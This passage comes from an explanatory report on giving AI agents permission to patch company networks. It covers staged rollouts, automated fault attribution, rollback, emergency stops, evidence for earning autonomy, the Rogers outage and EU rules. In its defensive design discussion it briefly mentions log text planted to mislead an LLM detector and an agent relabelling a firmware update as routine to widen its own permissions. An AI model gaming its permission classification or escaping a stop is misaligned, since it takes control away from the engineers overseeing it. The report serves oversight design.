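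Next, the software compares the patched machines with similar unpatched ones over the same hours. Comparing them only with their own past could mislead, because a busy Monday raises error counts everywhere. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the health checks that every change to Meta's production systems must pass. It reports that comparing changed machines with unchanged ones was more useful than setting fixed limits, because the comparison automatically allows for daily and weekly patterns. If the patched machines do worse, the rollout stops. Otherwise it moves to a larger group and the process repeats.

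### How large the groups must be

If a patch breaks a share $q$ of machines at random, the chance that a group of $n$ contains at least one broken machine is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a patch breaks 1% of machines, a group of 50 has a 39% chance of including a broken one, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. If a patch breaks only three of the company's 3,000 machines, the group would need about 1,900 machines for the same 95% chance. Small groups work best against patches that break the most machines. If a patch breaks every machine, the problem shows up in the first group and the damage is limited to those 50 machines.

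A patch can break a machine in the group without anyone suspecting the patch. Suppose 1% of machines crash on an ordinary day and a faulty patch doubles that rate. A group of 300 would then average three crashes without the patch and six with it. A rule that stops the rollout at six crashes would catch only 55% of such patches and would also stop 8% of sound ones. For this reason, Meta's engineers can skip a check on groups too small to give a clear result.

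Even a large group may not include a rare type of machine. If the patch breaks only the 12 machines with an unusual disk controller, a random group of 300 has a 28% chance of containing none of them. Deliberately adding one avoids this if the inventory records disk controllers. If the payroll server is the only machine of its kind, only a test on a copy can reveal a fault before the patch reaches the server itself.

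A larger group also doesn't help with faults that take time to appear. At Microsoft, one update to network software caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after installation. A fault that affects only the month-end payroll run could stay hidden for weeks.

### What waiting costs

Waiting longer reveals more faults but leaves more machines open to attack. The table compares a fast schedule with the default delays that Microsoft's *Windows update policies* listed in 2024 for Windows Autopatch, its service for updating companies' computers. The group sizes are illustrative.

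| Group | Machines | Chance that a 1% fault has broken a machine by then | Fast schedule | Microsoft's delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39% | At once | At once |
| 2 | 250 | 95% | After 4 hours | After 1 day |
| 3 | 900 | Over 99.9% | After 1 day | After 6 days |
| 4 | 1,800 | Certain | After 2 days | After 9 days |

The average machine waits 1.5 days for a patch on the fast schedule and 7.3 days with Microsoft's delays. About 63% of the attacked flaws in CrowdSec's data were first attacked within a week. After a week, the slower schedule would still leave 1,800 machines unpatched. But the fast schedule would patch those machines before some of the 72-hour crashes had appeared.

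A company can shorten the waits when a patch fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Microsoft's *Windows quality updates* describes an approach that partly does this for emergency patches. Groups whose normal delay has already passed receive the patch the same day, while the others still wait their turn. The company can also isolate machines that are still waiting, which NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems*, a guide from the US standards institute, demonstrates as an alternative to patching. The example company could cut a vulnerable server off from the internet until its turn comes.

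### Letting software stop the rollout

A person watching a dashboard may miss a slow increase in errors or blame the wrong change. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that judged whether errors were rising and which change was responsible for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The system combined performance measurements, failure records such as crashes and restarts, and a log of which update reached which machine and when. It forecast the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and flagged any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

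Gandalf then had to work out which update was responsible. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. On each machine, a fault counted as a vote against every update installed before it. It counted in favour of every update installed after it, because an update can't cause a fault that came first. Each update received a score:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i-B+1}{B+1}$$

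Here $P_i$ is the number of faults within one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole period since the update, and $B$ is the number in the 72 hours before it. The weights $w_i$ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. A period adds to the score only if $P_i$ exceeds $B$.

Suppose 40 servers crash within an hour of receiving a patch. The same servers had received a new backup program two days earlier, and three similar crashes had occurred shortly before that. The patch scores about 34, while the backup program scores about 7 because the crashes fall outside its one-hour and 24-hour periods.

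Gandalf also ignored an update unless it could account for at least 80% of the machines with the fault. A statistical classifier then decided whether enough machines and customers were affected to stop the rollout. A quick analysis took about five minutes and covered the hour before and after each update. A slower one took about three hours and covered 30 days.

For the software that runs customers' virtual machines, Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms in 2018 were correct (its precision) and that it caught every serious fault (100% recall). For the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. The 99.8% looks wrong. Gandalf raised 37 correct alarms and missed two faults, which gives a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% matches the share of roughly 1,200 rollouts in which Gandalf missed no faults, but nearly all of those rollouts were fault-free.

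Gandalf sometimes stopped the wrong rollout. One update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble. When a customer's later update failed because the folder was missing, Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. Engineers also made mistakes. One team dismissed an alarm as unrelated to its update, and the release manager asked to override the alarm. After a second alarm, the team investigated further and found that its update was at fault.

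Meta's newer system can roll a change back automatically or pause it for an engineer. It also checks other services that depend on the changed one. Engineers learn to ignore a check that often raises false alarms, and Meta cut the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% within a year. KL and colleagues give no comparable figure for the faults their checks missed.

*Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proposes using language models to detect faulty changes and trace their causes. Such a model could help engineers investigate, but text planted in the logs could mislead it. A simple rule in ordinary software is therefore a safer way to trigger a stop to the rollout. The example company, with only 3,000 machines, also has too little data for much of Gandalf's analysis. Its first rule could be to stop the rollout whenever two servers fail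 to restart.

### Undoing a change

The company can't stage the new firewall rule because it has only one firewall, so limiting the damage from a bad change depends on rollback. Many network devices keep their earlier configurations, and Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes how Juniper devices store each one as a numbered file. An engineer or agent can then restore the previous version if they can still reach the device.

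A confirmation timer can reverse a change even when the change has cut off access to the device. The device applies the new configuration but returns to the old one unless it receives a confirmation in time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends this for checking that a change hasn't blocked management access, and the default wait in IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* is 300 seconds. With that default, the one-line list in the earlier three-router example would have locked the engineers out of R3 for five minutes before the router removed it. Mike (2022), a network engineer, recalls mistakes that meant sending someone to a site hours away, and writes that confirmed changes have put an end to them.

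A rollback timer, which undoes a change unless it is confirmed in time, is useless if the agent confirms every change as soon as the device accepts it. A separate program should confirm the change only after testing the result with fresh data. For example, it could open a new login from the engineers' network, since an existing login might keep working after a change that blocks all new ones.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply the same idea to whole repairs. Stratus, the agent that Clark and colleagues later tested, records the system's state before a repair and carries out at most 20 commands. It then compares a severity score $\mu$ before and after. The score is a weighted sum of active alarms, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Stratus keeps the repair only if:

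$$\mu(\text{after}) \le \mu(\text{before})$$

If a repair fails, the software undoes everything and tries another. It rejects any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Stratus, running on GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 test problems when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved only three when it could retry without undoing them, and two when it had a single attempt. Undoing helped because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample is small and the model is old, but that reason probably still applies. However, Stratus would keep a firewall rule that is too broad, because such a rule sets off no alarms.

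Rollback can also destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had since edited. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and otherwise left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. On a firewall, restoring last night's configuration could remove a rule that an engineer added this morning to block an attack. Software should therefore read the current configuration again before undoing anything.

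### Where rollback fails

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the system must be able to write it back without outside help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Several parts of an ordinary patching job fail at least one of these conditions.

| Change | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
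| Browser update | Reinstall the old version | Some lost working time |
| New firewall rule | Restore the old rules | Attackers or data that got through in the meantime |
| Patch that converts the order database | Restore a backup | Loss of all orders since the backup |
| Firmware update | Reinstall the old version, if the device accepts it | A device that no longer starts |
| Deletion of old backups | None | The whole loss |

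Databases are hard to roll back because they keep changing after the patch. A new version of the order-processing software may convert the database to a format that the old version can't read. Returning to the old version then means restoring the backup, which erases the orders that have arrived since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this data loss on a small scale. When they undid the creation of a table, the database looked exactly as it had before, but a row someone had added later was gone.

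A machine that doesn't start can't receive an instruction to roll back, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. A patch can also damage the recovery tools. Action1's *Microsoft Windows Emergency / Out-of-Band Update Coverage* describes security updates from August 2025 that broke Windows' recovery and reset functions. A company should therefore test rollback on a machine that already has the new patch.

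Little research on AI agents covers how to undo their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing an agent's effects on outside systems were even rarer.

### A rule for irreversible changes

The earlier cost calculation shows how much a working rollback is worth. Let $u$ be the chance that monitoring notices a wrong change and rollback repairs it. If a repaired mistake costs $c$ and an unrepaired one costs $C$, a wrong change costs on average:

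$$uc+(1-u)C$$

Suppose a repaired mistake costs \$10,000 and everything else stays as in the original example.

| Chance of noticing and repairing a mistake | Average cost of a mistake | Accuracy needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | \$1,000,000 | 99.81% |
| 90% | \$109,000 | 98.3% |
| 99% | \$19,900 | 90.9% |

A reliable rollback raises the tolerable error rate from about one change in 530 to one in 11. But $u$ is close to zero for mistakes that nobody notices, however good the backups are.

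Waghmare and Sufi propose a classification under which an agent could never carry out an irreversible action alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is less strict and requires explicit authorization for actions that nobody can compensate for. A complete ban seems too broad, because deleting a temporary file is irreversible but harmless. Reversibility alone also isn't enough, since a company can reverse a payday outage and still suffer badly from it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their classes don't measure severity.

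A system should make a change without approval only if the company could bear the loss that would remain after rollback. If it couldn't, the company should first try to make the change reversible, for example by keeping the old database format alongside the new one for a month or holding deleted files for 30 days. If part of the job is still irreversible, the system can prepare everything up to that point and then ask a person for approval.

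The rule depends on knowing what is reversible, and that is often unclear. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use, and one of them then reviewed a sample with an AI system's help. The reviewer agreed with the original label for only 75 of 148 tools, and in 67 cases rated the action as harder to undo than the label indicated. A company should treat a change as irreversible until somebody has undone it in a test.

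### Limiting speed and reach

Blast radius means the number and importance of the systems that one wrong change can harm. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an AI system that repairs Azure's network and estimates the blast radius before each action. It checks which services would suffer if the action failed, whether enough spare equipment is available, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the action and calls an engineer. Malik reports that none of the system's unnecessary repairs affected customers, but doesn't say how many repairs it made, so readers can't calculate how rare serious mistakes are.

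A simpler limit for duplicate equipment is to change one copy at a time. AWS avoids changing more than one of a region's separate zones at once, so a bad change can't disable them all. The example company can do the same with its two order-processing servers, patching the second only after the first has handled real orders.

A rate limit gives people and software time to react. If a tool patches $v$ machines an hour, monitoring takes $t_1$ hours to notice a fault, and stopping the tool takes another $t_2$ hours, then the fault can reach up to $v(t_1+t_2)$ machines. Microsoft warns that a pause in Windows Autopatch can take up to eight hours to reach the computers, because that is about how often they check for new instructions. At 100 machines an hour, with one hour to notice the fault and eight to stop, up to 900 machines could receive the bad patch.

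A rollout that stops by default is a better solution than slower patching. The company patches each group only after the monitoring software has approved the previous one, so the rollout stops automatically if that software crashes or loses its connection.

### An emergency stop

An emergency stop must work even if the agent is faulty or under an attacker's control, so it can't be a message asking the agent to stop. The company should be able to withdraw the agent's credentials and block its jobs in the deployment tool, including those already waiting. Staff need a way to do this that doesn't depend on the network the agent is changing. They should also practise it, so that they find problems like the eight-hour delay above before an outage.

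Stopping an agent partway through a change can also do harm. An agent that has lost its credentials can't finish the change or undo it, and a device that loses power during a firmware update may never start again. The stop should therefore prevent new steps but let each device complete the one in progress. Confirmation timers and a separate rollback program with its own credentials can then repair what the agent left half done.

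Software can also trigger a partial stop. In Malik's design, too many failures with one type of incident reduce the agent's authority for that type. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system goes back to giving advice.

### When automated systems react to one another

A network usually has several automated systems, and even if each behaves sensibly on its own, they can undo each other's changes. Suppose a health checker removes a patch from a slow server, and an hour later a compliance program detects that the patch is missing and reinstalls it. The server slows down again, and the cycle can repeat all night, with a restart each time. Health checks also made an existing problem worse in the 2025 AWS outage.

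Separate limits can also add up. If five systems may each take 5% of the servers out of service, together they can take out a quarter. The limit has to apply to the total, which requires a shared record of which servers are out of service and why.

Stratus avoids conflicts among its agents by letting only one make changes at a time. This is easy to check but slow, and it doesn't restrain programs outside Stratus. If agents work in parallel, undoing one agent's changes must not undo another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it, so that software can reverse a single task. It also notes that research on coordinated rollback hasn't covered an agent that changes files, databases and web services in the same job.

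Until better methods exist, a company can at least stop the loops after one rollback. Neither the health checker nor the compliance program should change the server again until a person has decided whether the patch stays.

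## How can a system earn permission to act alone?

A company can let an AI system earn permission to act alone for one class of change at a time, and withdraw it after a failure. For frequent changes that do little harm if they fail, such as browser updates, a short run of good results may be enough. For changes that are rare or could do serious harm, a convincing record could take years to build, so permission has to depend mainly on checks, staged rollouts and tested rollback.

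### Five steps towards acting alone

An AI system can start by writing a plan for every patching job, but nobody sees the plan until staff have done the job their own way. If the system's plan differs from what staff did, an engineer judges both without knowing which came from the system. This takes some of the engineer's time, but it puts nothing at risk and measures the system's accuracy before any approver has corrected its mistakes.

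The company can then widen the system's permission in four further steps.

| Step | What the system does | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Writes plans that staff don't see | Its plans do as well as the staff's, including on unusual jobs | Already the lowest step |
| Advise | Recommends changes that staff carry out | Staff rarely have to correct it, and no recommendation would have caused serious harm | More corrections, or a dangerous recommendation |
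| Act after approval | Carries out each change once an engineer agrees | Enough clean changes, approvers who catch planted errors, and a rollback that works in tests | A harmful change, or approvers who stop checking |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces a change, waits, then starts | Staff veto planted bad plans in time, and the record stays clean | A harmful change, or a planted plan that nobody vetoes |
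| Act alone | Makes the change and reports it | To stay here: clean audits of a random sample | A serious failure, more rollbacks, or a new model, tool or type of equipment |

A system that plans well may still carry out its plans badly, for example by ignoring an error message halfway through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore doesn't accept good analysis as evidence that a system can act alone. It also treats results from a test environment as specific to that environment. Silent work can qualify a system to advise, but to act alone it first needs a record of real changes made under approval.

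Several published schemes make promotion slow and demotion fast. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose an agent that starts by only observing and can never promote itself. It moves up only if people correct it rarely and less often over time, and a person records a decision to promote it. Software demotes it automatically if the quality of its work drops. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

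This asymmetry makes sense because promoting a good system a week late usually does little harm, while leaving a faulty one in charge for a week may do a lot. But counting cycles is a weak test, since a cycle may contain two changes or two thousand. Each demotion also returns work to staff, possibly on a busy night. A waiting period before the next promotion at least keeps the system from moving up and down every few days.

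In the Azure network system described earlier, Malik bases promotion on five measures: the success rate, the time to repair a fault, the share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, the number of rollbacks, and how often people override the agent. The system must keep meeting a threshold for each measure, but Malik doesn't publish the thresholds. In the reported results, the system resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person and made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases. An error rate near 5% would be too high for acting alone in the earlier cost example, but could be acceptable where an unnecessary repair does almost no harm.

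A system's actual autonomy may also differ from what the company has configured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) counts an agent as working under human approval only if the logs show people making real decisions. If they approve everything by reflex, the paper places the agent in the next tier of autonomy, regardless of its settings. A company that discovers this should either repair the approval step or admit that the system is already acting alone and assess whether it has earned permission to do so.

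### How many clean changes are enough?

Suppose a system has made $n$ changes without a failure. If its true error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the changes are independent, the chance of such a run is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives the earlier requirement of about 1,600 clean changes to support an error rate below 0.19%.

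People tend to settle for too few trials. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean changes can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%, so they are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is not an estimate of the chance that the next change will fail.

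A period without incidents is weak evidence of reliability unless somebody counts the changes the system made. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that reconsiders an agent's permissions after a quarter in which the agent's routine updates caused no trouble. If the agent made 30 updates that quarter, its error rate could still be as high as 10%.

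The number of clean changes a company needs depends on what a mistake costs. The table uses the error limits from the earlier cost and rollback examples and assumes 100 independent changes a month.

| Cost of a wrong change | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean changes needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10,000 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 days |
| \$1,000,000, with 99% of mistakes noticed and repaired | 9.1% | 32 | 10 days |
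| \$1,000,000, with 90% of mistakes noticed and repaired | 1.7% | 175 | 2 months |
| \$1,000,000 | 0.19% | 1,600 | 16 months |
| \$10,000,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 12 years |

Working rollback shortens the wait from 16 months to ten days, but the company then has to show that rollback works 99% of the time, which by the same rule takes about 300 successful tests. Those tests are much easier to arrange, because engineers can break a spare machine as often as they like instead of waiting for the AI system to make mistakes. A company in a hurry should therefore focus on testing its monitoring and rollback.

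A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, about half the limit, has only a 20% chance of completing 1,600 changes without a failure. The company can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows one or two failures. About 2,500 changes with no more than one failure, or 3,300 with no more than two, would support the same 0.19% limit. A system with an error rate of 0.05% would pass the 1,600-change test 45% of the time and the 3,300-change test 77% of the time.

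The company has to choose the test beforehand, since extending it after every failure gives a bad system extra chances. Taneja and Weber's rule has this weakness. A rejected change resets an agent's count to zero, but the agent can start again any number of times. For a 5% error limit, it needs 59 changes in a row without a rejection. By their formula, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would pass after 392 approvals on average, and one that is wrong 10% of the time after about 5,000. Keeping the whole record, including the failures, would expose both agents' errors.

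Even a system that has passed the test will eventually fail. At an error rate of 0.19%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 changes is 85%. Taneja and Weber recommend that a company that needs to limit failures per quarter start with that limit and work backwards. They also note that a company testing many classes separately will promote some by luck. If it tests 20 classes that are all slightly too unreliable, it can expect to promote one.

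*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that some changes are too rare for a company's own record to justify more autonomy, even if every result so far has been clean. The example company updates the firmware of its only firewall perhaps four times a year, so 1,600 updates would take 400 years.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and most past changes are usually routine. If 95% of the company's changes are routine, a record of 1,600 contains only 80 unusual ones. Even if all 80 went well, the error rate on unusual changes could be almost 4%. The company can limit the permission to routine changes or deliberately test more unusual ones.

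The changes are also rarely independent. If the system makes one decision and applies it to 3,000 laptops, the company has observed one decision, not 3,000. Changes made in the same week may share a patch, an inventory and a misunderstanding. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such clusters. With groups of $m$ changes and a correlation of $r$ between changes in the same group, the effective number is:

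$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If the 1,600 changes came in 16 monthly groups of 100, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 147 independent changes. The upper bound on the error rate would then be 2%, ten times the limit.

Approvers can also hide how often the system is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time and approvers catch 80% of its mistakes. Only about 0.2% of the changes that reach the network will be wrong, which looks almost good enough. Once the system acts without approvers, that rate rises to 1%. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software for granting such permissions, acknowledge that their approval records can't close this gap.

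A high approval rate can hide an agent's errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer who corrects the same error in every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would make that error every time if it acted alone. The company should therefore score the agent's proposals before anyone edits them. A drop in edits doesn't prove that the agent has improved, because the reviewer may have stopped looking. That is probably what has happened if rollbacks rise as edits fall. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to test whether the reviewer catches them.

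A system's past record is less reliable after a model update, because the new version may fail at jobs the old one handled well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may use. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, though renewal could be quicker after a minor update. *Soei* (2026) would automatically demote a coding agent if an upgrade made its results worse in repeated tests.

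If the developer releases a new model every few months, a class of change that needs 16 months of evidence will never qualify. The company can keep using the old version for as long as the supplier supports it, while the new one runs alongside it without making changes. Having the new version repeat old jobs is quick, but doesn't show how the live network would have responded. Evidence about the verifier, the staged rollout and the rollback remains useful after an upgrade because those parts haven't changed, which is another reason to rely on them more than on the model's record.

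### How earlier success misled Rogers

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian telephone company Rogers made a configuration change that had received less scrutiny because an earlier change had succeeded. The change cut off mobile, home telephone and internet service for more than 12 million customers, some of them for over a day, and many could not reach emergency services. People made that change, but a company could make the same mistake when it gives an AI system more permission to act alone.

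The change belonged to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecommunications regulator commissioned, confirms that Rogers first rated the risk as "High" and then rated later changes in the series "Medium". By the sixth phase, an algorithm that gave weight to earlier successes had reduced the rating to "Low", so staff didn't have to examine the change more closely, get approval from senior colleagues or test it in a laboratory.

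While tidying the configuration of some routers, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited which routes those routers passed on. A flood of routes then reached the core routers, which carried traffic for the whole network and had no limit on how many routes they would accept. They crashed within minutes. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse.

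The earlier phases gave little information about this risk, because a successful change of another kind doesn't show that deleting the filter is safe. Even if all five had been independent trials of the same change, their success couldn't rule out a failure rate of 45%. The algorithm also let a good record reduce the rating without limit. A good record can lower the estimated chance of a mistake, but the possible damage was as large in the sixth phase as in the first.

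Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. According to Xona Partners, the new one would have rated the change "High" because it belonged to a restricted type, regardless of how earlier changes had gone. Xona Partners adds that the algorithm is complex and that only practice will show how well it works. An AI system needs a similar rule, so that no number of successful browser updates can earn it permission to edit the routes between core routers.

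### What existing schemes measure

IT departments had a way to grant standing permission long before AI agents. ITIL, a widely used guide to managing IT services, calls a low-risk, familiar and fully documented procedure a "standard change". Managers assess and approve the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without asking again. If somebody alters the procedure, managers must assess it again.

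Approving a procedure under ITIL works well for an AI system that chooses among fixed procedures, but much less well for one that writes its own commands. Such a system may do the same job differently each time, and the approval covers only one way of doing it. ITIL also leaves each company to decide how much experience makes a procedure low-risk.

Telephone companies use levels from the TM Forum, an industry association, to describe how far their networks run themselves. Telecoms Tech News' *level 4 autonomous networks explained* reports that the association scores awareness, analysis, decision and execution, which are much like the four stages of automation described earlier, as well as intent, the goal the network should meet. At Level 4 the system does the first four while people still help to set the goal, and at Level 5 it sets its own goals. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation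 Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* breaks the work into processes and tasks, and can apply to part of a network. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in November 2025 the association presented 37 certifications for progress towards Level 4.

A certificate of this kind describes how much work the system does, but its level doesn't measure how often that work goes wrong. The middle of the scale is also loosely defined. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces a similar scheme from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards. The scheme labels each task "Human", "System" or "Human & System", but doesn't specify how the two should share a task. A task could therefore get the same label whether the person approving the system's work is careful or careless.

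Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still be given little of it. To measure an agent's autonomy, they suggest testing it first without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a required success rate. The level reflects the least help it needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can recognise a consequential action and how to keep approvers from agreeing to everything.

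Bilal and colleagues set requirements for each of their levels. Before a system may make even limited changes, it must show exactly what it would change, estimate the risk and provide evidence that rollback will work. They present this as a template that nobody has yet validated at every level, and they let each company set its own risk limits.

The most useful scheme for sorting changes comes from Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, who sets a maximum level for each action by five criteria:

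- how much harm a wrong action would do
- how quickly the company can undo it
- whether there is time for a person to review it
- whether something independent of the AI system can check it
- whether an attacker can influence it

Under these rules, a system may install a patch without individual approval if the patch has passed fixed tests, goes to a small group first and rolls back automatically. A person must be able to veto the installation and audit a sample afterwards. Only people may change the limits. Ghanem leaves a named person in the company to define "high" and "low" for each criterion, so two companies could apply the same rules and reach different answers.

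| Scheme | What it measures | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard changes | Whether a procedure is familiar, documented and low-risk | How much experience is enough |
| TM Forum levels | Which tasks people and systems do | How they share a task, and how many errors are acceptable |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | The role left to the user | Which actions are consequential |
| Bilal and colleagues' levels | The tools, evidence and safeguards at each level | The numerical limits on risk |
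| Ghanem's criteria | The highest level suitable for an action | What counts as high or low |

These schemes help a company decide which changes an AI system could ever be allowed to make alone. The company still needs the count of clean changes to help it decide whether a particular system has earned that permission.

### A permission table for the patching example

The following table is an illustration for the example company, not a recommendation for every network. "Act" means the system makes the change without approval, "ask" means it makes the change after approval, and "advise only" means an engineer makes the change.

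| Class of change | Reversibility | Blast radius | Urgency | Permission | What could widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser updates on laptops | Easy: reinstall the old version | Small, with a staged rollout | Often high | Act | Already the widest |
| Server operating systems | Partial: restoring a backup loses recent orders | Order processing or payroll | Varies | Ask | Rollback tests and a long record on duplicate servers |
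| Firewall firmware | Poor: the device may not start again | All internet traffic | High if attacks have begun | Advise only | A second firewall that can take over |
| Login systems | Partial: restoring old data can undo password changes | Everyone, including the engineers who would repair it | High if attacks have begun | Advise only | Tested emergency accounts that don't depend on the login system |

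Browser updates qualify first because mistakes do little harm and the company makes enough updates for the system to build a record quickly. Server updates need approval because a patch might convert a database or break the order-processing software. The company could let the system patch test servers alone, which would also give it a record on machines similar to the production servers.

The two "advise only" classes could be the most urgent, and in the earlier example a costly delay lowered the accuracy the system needed before acting to about 93%. But the company would need 42 clean firmware updates to show even that accuracy, which would take more than ten years. If a faulty update disables the only firewall, it could also cost more than the \$1,000,000 used in the calculation.

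Ghanem says the machine can't take actions outside the agreed limits, even when they can't wait for approval. That is strict, but the limits could still allow a reversible step until an engineer is available, such as blocking outside access to a vulnerable login page. The page's users would lose access for a few hours, but the system wouldn't have to change the login software.

Ordinary software should decide which row applies to each change, because an agent that classifies its own changes can give itself more permission by labeling a firmware update as routine. The job in the running example spans several rows and includes a firewall rule that an engineer should approve. The system can start on the laptops that can already reach the download server while the rule and the server patches wait for approval. If the system can't separate the parts of a job, the strictest permission that applies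 to any part should apply to the whole job.

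## What do laws and official guidance require, and who answers for a wrong change?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law that requires a person to approve each change an AI system makes to an ordinary company's network. Banks, operators of essential services and government agencies face stricter rules. Most of those rules predate AI agents and cover any change, whoever makes it. When a change goes wrong, the company that runs the network is usually the first to answer for it, even if a supplier caused the mistake.

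| Rules | Who must follow them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and most other financial companies | In force since January 2025 |
| NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy and health | In force through national laws |
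| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | Companies that handle card payments | Binding by contract |
| NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls | US federal agencies | In force |
| US federal patch deadlines | US federal agencies | Apply in full from about 7 December 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-40 and the 2026 guidance on AI agents | Nobody | Voluntary |

An ordinary company in the EU must also protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. If an agent accidentally deletes a customer database, the company may have to report a data breach within 72 hours of discovering it.

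### Why the EU AI Act may not cover patching tools

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". The duty also covers systems that only advise. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on recommendations. Requiring awareness is modest, since developers in the survey described earlier who knew of problems with agents were no more careful.

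Most corporate patching tools probably fall outside the high-risk class. The closest category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, such as large data centres and public telephone networks. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if its provider intends it as a safety component, it helps run critical infrastructure, and the authorities have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. A tool that patches a retailer's laptops meets none of these conditions.

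Even a designated operator's patching tool may not meet the first condition. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In its draft examples, the European Commission includes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre but excludes systems that optimise a network or manage trouble tickets.

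A tool that also changes routes and firewall rules is harder to classify because it isn't solely for cybersecurity. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can count as a safety component just because its failure would endanger people or property. The Rogers outage left people unable to reach emergency services, so an AI system that edits a telephone company's core routers might qualify. The Commission's exclusion of network optimisation suggests that it would not. DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

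According to Cuatrecasas, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so adding a human approver doesn't take it out of that class. But the Commission excludes one system for electricity grids partly because it only warns an operator and cannot act. A tool that only advises may therefore be easier to keep outside the class than one that acts.

The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. McCann FitzGerald says systems already in use by that date remain exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. It is unclear whether replacing the AI model would count as a significant change.

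### Change control under DORA, NIS2 and card-payment rules

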